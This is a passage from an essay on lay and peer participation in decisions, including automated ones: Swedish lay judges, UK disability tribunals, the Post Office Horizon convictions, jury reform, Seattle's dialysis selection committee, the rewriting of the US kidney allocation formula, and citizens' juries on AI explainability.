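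Lay judges can change verdicts in Sweden, where three of them usually sit with one professional judge. Political parties nominate them. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson studied a court in Gothenburg that assigned lay judges to cases effectively at random. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were more likely to be convicted if a lay judge came from the far-right Sweden Democrats. In cases with a female victim, convictions were more likely if a lay judge came from the Left Party. Lay judges from both parties also drew their more centrist colleagues towards their own position. Parties propose many of the lay judges in Germany and Norway too, and this method of appointment can introduce a bias that choosing lay judges at random would dilute.

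Legal professionals make it easier for a court to give reasons. This was one attraction of mixed courts for Norway, which replaced its juries with them and heard its last jury verdict in 2019. Spain kept its jury but requires written reasons, which jurors prepare with the help of a legally trained clerk. This arrangement would suit a panel of claimants, since the clerk could put the decision into proper legal form without voting on it. But Spanish lawyers have argued about how far the clerk's help should go, and whoever drafts the reasons may influence the result.

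Hans and colleagues suggest testing whether lay members become more independent if they speak before the professional does, or if they first discuss the case among themselves. They also note that lay judges are more willing to speak when they know something about the subject. A claimant who has budgeted on €620 a month might therefore speak up more readily in Ruth's case than a retired banker would.

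### Disability appeals in Britain

British disability appeals come close to this arrangement. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability. A health professional assesses how well the applicant can manage activities such as cooking, washing and walking, and an official turns the assessment into points and decides on an award. An applicant who disagrees must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal, where a judge, a doctor and a disability member hear the case and decide it afresh.

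The law requires the disability member to have experience of disabled people's needs. This can come from paid or voluntary work with disabled people, or from being disabled. So the member may be a peer, but could also be a nurse or an occupational therapist, whose role is closer to expert review. If Ruth lived in Britain, a judge would normally hear her housing-benefit appeal alone.

A peer's knowledge could matter a great deal in decisions about Personal Independence Payment, because claimants count as able to do an activity only if they can do it safely and repeatedly. An assessor might see a woman walk 50 metres down a corridor and award no points. Someone who has lived with the same illness might ask her what she did the next day, and learn that she spent it in bed.

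Between 2018 and 2025, claimants won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the PIP appeals that reached a hearing, according to the government's tribunal statistics. The disability member is only one of several possible causes of this success rate. Most people who are refused PIP never appeal. In recent years, about one in 12 of all PIP decisions led to an appeal and tribunals overturned about one in 25, so the cases that reach a hearing are far from typical. Claimants also bring new medical letters and explain in person what the form left out. When tribunals began to record why they had overturned benefit decisions, convincing spoken evidence was a leading reason, and a judge and a doctor sitting without a disability member would have heard it too.

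Appeals about Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their ability to work, went to a judge and a doctor without a disability member. In 2018–19, claimants won nearly three-quarters of these hearings, about the same as for PIP. Claimants can therefore have a high success rate without a disability member on the panel. This does not prove that the member has no effect, because the two benefits have different rules and different claimants.

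Without the disability member, the judge would have the casting vote, so the member's vote changes the result only when it supports the doctor against the judge. If the judge and doctor disagree in 10 per cent of appeals, and the disability member sides with the doctor in half of those, the vote changes 5 per cent of results. The member could change many more by asking questions that persuade the others. Measuring both effects would take a randomised trial in which some panels sit without a disability member.

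In 2016 the government proposed that tribunals should have a single member unless their senior judge decided otherwise. Disability groups objected, and the government dropped that default the following year but left the senior judge free to change the panels. Temporary rules in 2020 allowed smaller panels during the pandemic. The charity JUSTICE says the Courts and Tribunals Bill now before Parliament would reform the leadership of tribunals, but mentions no change to their membership in its summary of the Bill.

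### The Post Office convictions

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as small businesses, had to make up any shortfall between their cash and the amount Horizon calculated. Bugs in Horizon created false shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

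A legal presumption helped the prosecutors. A 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. A defendant needs some evidence to challenge the presumption, but most of the evidence about Horizon was available only to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

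The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She was one of the few defendants with a computer expert. He could suggest what might have gone wrong, but he did not get the records he needed to check. The defence asked the court to stop the case for this reason, and the court refused. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In October 2010 the jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison.

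Neither the jury nor the defence knew that Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, or that its staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. A few days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers had received a report about a bug that had affected dozens of branches, but they did not pass it on. The twelve jurors could not make up for this by reasoning well, because the evidence they were given was misleading, as in Dietrich and List's model.

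Juries also decided fewer cases than the number of convictions suggests. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting after the Post Office offered to drop a theft charge, and others went before magistrates. Some juries did acquit. One cleared Suzanne Palmer in 2007. She later recalled that the jurors had asked what she was supposed to do if she disagreed with Horizon's figure, and that the Post Office had no answer. That was a good question from people with no technical training. But her acquittal, like the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, settled only the case at hand, and the next jury did not hear about it.

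Sub-postmasters found the pattern by comparing their cases. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, organised others into a campaign group. In the end, 555 people sued the Post Office. The High Court made the company disclose much more about the system than the criminal courts had, and in December 2019 it ruled that bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and legislation quashed most of the rest in 2024.

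Peers were useful here because they could compare hundreds of cases, which no single jury could do. The lawsuit also gave them a court that could demand documents. To have similar advantages, a panel of claimants would need to see the software's error records and know how many similar complaints there were.

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to change the presumption, and the consultation closed that April. One difficulty is deciding which kinds of evidence the change should cover, because few people want prosecutors to prove the reliability of every text message or breathalyser. JUSTICE's summary of the Courts and Tribunals Bill mentions changes to the rules on admissible evidence, but not to this presumption.

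### Delay and the right to a jury

The same Bill has caused a long dispute about whether England and Wales can keep holding so many jury trials. In June 2026 nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, where juries sit. Anderson, a member of the House of Lords, puts the backlog at twice its pre-pandemic level. Almost a third of the cases had been waiting a year or more, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

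The government had asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, to propose reforms. JUSTICE explains that he recommended replacing jury trial with trial by a mixed court of a judge and two magistrates in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. The government went further and proposed trial by a judge alone, which would have removed lay people from these trials.

Supporters of the change argued that slow justice harms victims as well as defendants. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 contributions to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2024-26*, David Lammy, then justice secretary, described victims who had learned three or four times that their trial could not go ahead. In Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, a supporter of the Bill quotes the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Burnett, who expected an "enormous" time saving in less serious cases. The attorney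 general of Ontario, where judges already try some cases alone, told MPs that such trials were faster.

The government expected a trial without a jury to take about a fifth less time, but this saving applies only to the trials that would move to a judge alone. If those trials take up a tenth of the court's time, the court saves 2 per cent of its time overall. The Institute for Government, a think tank, made a similar objection and estimated that judge-only trials would save less than 2 per cent of the Crown Court's time. Much of the delay comes from other causes, such as too few judges and lawyers, or defendants who arrive late from prison.

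Opponents also objected on principle. The Jury Alliance, a campaign group, calls juries a check on the government and a protection against biased judges and unfair prosecutions. It also claims that no jury will convict someone under an unjust law, but juries have enforced many such laws. The argument for juries as a check on the government is stronger when the government badly wants a conviction than in an ordinary theft case.

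On 4 October 2026 the new justice secretary, Alex Norris, gave up the plan for judge-only trials in these cases. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that the committee welcomed the decision but wants evidence that the magistrates' courts can handle the extra work the rest of the Bill would give them. That work could be considerable:

- defendants would lose their right to choose a jury trial for offences that either court can try, and the court would decide instead;
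- ministers could raise the longest sentence that magistrates may impose from 12 months to 18 or 24;
- a convicted person would need permission to appeal from the magistrates' court, and would no longer get an automatic rehearing of the whole case;
- a judge could still sit alone in long and technical fraud trials.

The Bill would therefore move many cases from one group of lay people to another. Magistrates are quicker, but they are volunteers selected and trained by the state who may hear hundreds of cases, whereas jurors are drawn at random and usually leave after one trial. The restriction on appeals would also make mistakes in magistrates' courts harder to correct. The Bill is not yet law. The House of Lords began the report stage, the last detailed debate on amendments, on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

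An agency that set up panels of claimants would also have to pay for extra time. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to reconsider a file, and five claimants each need an hour to hear an appeal, the panel uses 20 times as much working time. For 200 appeals, that is 1,000 hours instead of 50. The agency could at least keep claimants from losing money during the delay by paying them until the panel meets. It would then overpay some people whose claims turn out to be too high, and have to decide whether to ask for the money back.

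## Lay committees and citizens' juries in medicine and public policy

Courts tell their lay members what law to apply, but doctors in Seattle gave no rule to the small, mostly lay committee they asked in 1961 to choose which kidney patients would get life-saving treatment. That choice involved no software, but software now ranks Americans who are waiting for a kidney transplant, using a formula that patients helped to change. Citizens' juries are even further removed from individual cases.

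### Choosing patients in Seattle

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. At first doctors could keep a patient on it only briefly, because connecting the machine destroyed an artery and a vein each time. In 1960 Belding Scribner of the University of Washington devised a Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so treatment could continue for years. Sanford (2010), in *What Scribner Wrought*, reports that the centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients.

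The county medical society appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon to choose the patients. They worked anonymously and without pay. Six of the seven were lay people, but no seat went to a dialysis patient, so the committee had no peers. In an article for *Life* magazine, Alexander (1962) described the procedure:

1. Doctors removed patients whom they considered medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On their advice, the committee also excluded children and anyone over 45.
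2. The committee excluded people from outside Washington state, because the state's taxpayers had paid for the research.
3. Each remaining patient's own doctor wrote up the case, and the committee read it without the patient's name.
4. Members compared the candidates' age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, work record and prospects.
5. They talked until they had filled the vacancies. They never met the patients.

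According to Alexander, the exclusions improved a remaining candidate's odds from one in 50 to about one in four. By those figures, fixed rules eliminated about 46 of every 50 candidates, and the committee chose among only the other four by judging them as individuals.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two dialysis places and five candidates. The banker suggested dropping a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. According to Sanford, the banker replied that both were well off, so their deaths would not burden society. The surgeon thought that a businessman's church work showed he had the strength to cope with dialysis, and the lawyer answered that this strength would also help him endure a lingering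 death. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

Nobody had settled whether savings or faith should count for or against a patient, so members could use the same fact either way. The result also depended on who else was dying that month. Alexander concluded drily that a candidate should father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when there was little competition.

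The members knew their way of deciding was flawed. The state official said they were making life-or-death decisions "on a virtually intuitive basis" and wanted staff to investigate each case. The housewife wished she could meet the patients. The surgeon, who had nearly voted for a lottery, slept better after a committee case than after deciding about a patient of his own. His relief fits the earlier finding that people in groups each take a smaller share of the blame. It was also intended, since the minister thought the committee existed to spare doctors the emotional strain.

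*God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America* (Ross, 2012) reports that the committee's main criterion was "social worth", a patient's expected contribution to society, and that bioethicists condemned it as discriminatory. In 1967 the legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by middle-class suburban values, writing that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that broad discretion might have been justified while dialysis was experimental, but thought that after that any of the alternatives they considered would be better than comparing people's worth.

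One alternative, a lottery, would have given Thoreau the same chance as the aircraft worker, but it would have ignored the six children, whom many people would want to take into account. A published rule could have given some weight to dependants and none to church work, and critics could then have argued about the rule.

Even a better committee would have left access unequal, because by 1965 patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the money for a young milkman, while a war veteran who did not want charity withdrew his application. The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when the centre could afford to treat every suitable patient doctors referred. The next year Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with kidney failure. More funding solved a problem that no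 selection procedure could have solved, but Ross reports that the annual cost rose from $280 million for 10,000 patients at the start to $39.5 billion for 382,000 patients in 2008.

### Rewriting the kidney formula

Congress could pay for more dialysis machines but could not buy more donated kidneys. In 2020, more than 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and software matched about 15,000 kidneys a year from dead donors. David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software, wrote a book about how the transplant network rewrote its formula for allocating kidneys between 2004 and 2014. In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, he described three successive proposals.

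The first proposal would have given each kidney to the person who would gain the most extra years of life from it. An independent group of analysts simulated the effect and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7 to 23 per cent, while the share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by about half.

The network discussed this plan at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, said the plan would punish him for having looked after himself. He had kept his kidneys working for decades, and so would need a transplant at an age when the formula gave him little chance of one. The network later dropped the plan.

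The second proposal reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest. For the rest, donor and recipient could be no more than 15 years apart in age, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The federal government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. The third version, which took effect in December 2014, kept the rule for the best fifth and allocated most of the others mainly by waiting time.

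The network also changed how it counted waiting time. It used to count from when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people with good access to doctors. It now counts from when the patient begins to need dialysis. If Daniel, the kidney patient with the missed appointments, had spent two years on dialysis before his hospital agreed to list him, the new rule would count those two years. After the change, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

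### What participation changed, and what it cost

Robinson judges participation by comparing what the experts got with what they had wanted before outsiders joined in. In a panel discussion transcribed in Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), he says that the experts got something "profoundly different", and that many are still angry that the formula does not maximise years of life. This is good evidence that the debate mattered, but it doesn't show how much patients contributed to the change. The simulation had already made the effect on older people obvious to everyone, and a legal objection stopped the second proposal.

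People also changed their minds during the debate. Robinson had expected public opinion to be something officials could collect, but found that participants formed their opinions by listening to one another. They never fully agreed. He describes them as worn down until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make.

That took ten years, and the compromise gave up some of the extra years of life that the first proposal promised. Taking part was also expensive, because people had to fly to meetings in hotels. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist got involved because his kidney doctor was on the policy committee. A patient without such contacts would probably not have known about the meetings. Robinson does not recommend copying this haphazard outreach.

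He is more positive about the analysts, who published forecasts and audits in plain language so that patients did not need their own statisticians. The network's rules also give patients, donors and their families at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the formula. They can vote, but the other members can outvote them. Some insiders thought less of public comment. In an email that became public, a chief executive of the network compared it to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall.

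The debate also missed two large problems. The formula ranks people on the waiting list but doesn't affect who gets onto it, so it can't help someone like Daniel if he is never listed. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson explains that regulators grade hospitals on how well their transplants do. Hospitals therefore have a reason to avoid patients who may struggle to get to check-ups.

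The other problem was geography. The network offered organs first within fixed zones, and median waits for a kidney differed more than twofold between groups of states. Ten years of consultation about kidneys left the zones unchanged, and Robinson read thousands of pages of documents and found hardly any discussion of the problem. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less sick patient there. Within days, her lawsuit led the network to replace the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

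### Accuracy or an explanation

Citizens' juries try to avoid the haphazard attendance of public meetings. In February 2019 two British juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the systems less accurate. A health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

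The organisers advertised, mainly on a job website, and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population of England in characteristics such as age, ethnicity and education. Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 for five days. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries, the jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and data protection law and hearing two experts argue opposite sides. They then discussed four scenarios and voted on each.

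In every scenario, jurors chose between three imaginary systems. One explained its reasoning fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table gives the number of jurors who chose each.

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
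|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding between a criminal charge and rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They noted that stroke patients rarely get an explanation of their diagnosis anyway. In the hiring scenario, they thought an explanation would help applicants do better next time, and they doubted that there was a single best candidate. In the criminal scenario, they wanted offenders to know what to work on, and they worried that past data might be biased.

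One juror said of kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is true of a patient who gets a kidney, but one whom the software passes over may have good reason to ask why. If the scenario had been about Daniel's exclusion from the waiting list, the jurors might have valued an explanation more. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* supports this guess. Members of the British charity's own 2018 citizens' jury wanted more explanation when a decision could harm someone and would accept less when the benefit was large enough.

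The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. For the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported people after strokes. For the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scenarios harder to compare.

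The jurors also had to accept that explanations reduce accuracy, which is not always true. The two-item formula that matched COMPAS's accuracy, for example, is easy to explain. "Explanation" here meant an account of the system's reasoning. Huang and Grote argue that such an account may not help someone prove that a decision was wrong.

### How far to trust 36 votes

The two juries disagreed about job applicants, although both had followed the same programme with the same facilitators. In Coventry 14 of the 18 jurors chose the system with a partial explanation, while in Manchester the votes split equally between all three systems. Jurors spend days talking to each other, so one persuasive member can influence many votes, and the 36 votes are closer to evidence from two groups than from 36 separate people. The preference for accuracy in medicine is still convincing, because it was overwhelming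 and appeared in both cities. The criminal scenario produced no majority for any system, and replacing three jurors could have changed which system came first.

Careful selection does not remove every bias. Everyone who applied was willing to spend five days discussing AI, and people who cannot leave a job or a child for a week are hard to recruit with any payment the organisers are likely to offer.

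A jury can show what people think after they have learned about a subject, which an ordinary survey cannot. Before its jury met, the RSA commissioned a survey of 2,074 adults and found that 60 per cent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. Its jurors were more open to automated decisions, and some would have let software help decide their own pay rise if they knew the criteria. The jurors trusted the National Health Service with such systems much more than they trusted the police. Their conditions included independent audits, a legal right to an explanation, a right to appeal, and human oversight of significant decisions.

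It is hard to tell whether the jurors became more open because they knew more or because of how the organisers presented the subject. DeepMind, Google's AI company, paid for the process, although the RSA had an advisory board to protect its independence. Organisers could test their influence by giving several juries the same question but different witnesses.

### Electricity in Brussels

The RSA had at least asked under what conditions, "if any", automated decisions were appropriate. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe asking a jury of Brussels residents to guide an imaginary AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. They told the facilitators to discourage questions about whether to use AI at all, because their project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about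 if AI is necessary", and Pop Stefanija and Heyman agree that the restriction narrowed the discussion.

The organisers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers. Only 14 came to the first of the three day-long sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Even if the organisers had balanced the original 20 carefully, a group of nine can easily lack anyone who depends on a medical device at home. The expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers could have invited people who already shared energy with their neighbours, but did not.

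In one exercise the jurors had to choose which of two fictional households should get power, knowing very little about either. This was close to the Seattle committee's task, and the jurors found it just as uncomfortable. They discussed solidarity and vulnerability, and came to suspect that some of these choices were too complex for an AI system.

They ended with a list of principles. The system should meet everyone's basic needs, favour disadvantaged people, avoid discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible, be open to audit and take account of objections. These principles are sensible, but they leave the hardest decision to the engineers, because in a shortage there may not be enough power to meet everyone's basic needs. A much more definite principle was that the system must not cut anyone off without first checking their situation. If Ruth's agency had followed that rule,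 someone would have telephoned her before 1 August.

No agency has to follow such advice. The British juries had some influence, since the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute used the results in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance tells organisations to consider the setting and the effect on the person. An agency would find it harder to quietly ignore a jury's recommendations if it had promised in advance to publish a reply to each one.

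### Deciding cases and setting rules

The Seattle committee chose between individuals, while the people who argued in Dallas influenced how software would rank everyone. The table shows which faults in an automated decision each kind of group could correct if it had the necessary powers.

| Fault | Group that decides cases | Group that sets rules |
|---|---|---|
| A false entry in one file | Can discover it by questioning the person | Never sees the file, but can require a check before the agency acts |
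| A rule that leaves out something important about one person | Can make an exception | Can write an exception if the situation is common enough |
| An unfair criterion or a badly chosen threshold | Can help only the people whose cases it hears | Can change it for everyone |
| The same software error in thousands of cases | May notice a pattern, but its rulings may not stop the error | Can order a correction if someone shows it the error records |
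| Different results for people in the same situation | May add to the problem | Can reduce it |
| People whom the software never considers | Usually never hears from them | Can include them if the question is on its agenda |

Setting rules also takes less time per person affected than reviewing appeals. Eighteen jurors who sit for five seven-hour days spend 630 hours, not counting witnesses and staff, and their rule would apply to every claimant. In the earlier example, a panel of claimants spent 1,000 hours on 200 appeals, each of which directly affected only one person. An agency can therefore justify spending more time on getting a rule right.

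But a bad rule also applies to everyone. Robinson mentions surveys in which the public wanted to give former alcoholics lower priority for liver transplants, even when they were likely to do better than other patients. A citizens' jury with that prejudice could write it into the formula and affect thousands of people, while an equally prejudiced panel hearing one appeal would harm one patient, who could at least respond.

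Rules can also make painful choices too easy to ignore. Robinson calls numbers a "moral anaesthetic", because it is less upsetting to say that one patient has more points than to say that another must go without. He thinks this sometimes helps people make unavoidable decisions. The Seattle committee fully felt how painful its choices were, but this did not make the choices fairer.

An agency could use both kinds of group and pass information from one to the other. Suppose a panel of claimants hears Ruth's appeal and waives the €310 because a hospital had discharged her brother at a day's notice. By the end of the year, it has recorded the same reason in 14 other cases. A citizens' jury could then recommend that relatives recovering from hospital treatment should not count as members of the household for the first eight weeks. If the legislature agreed, the new rule would protect claimants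 who never appeal, and the neighbour with the lodger could see that it did not depend on whom the panel liked. A claimant whose brother needed a ninth week would still have to ask for an exception.
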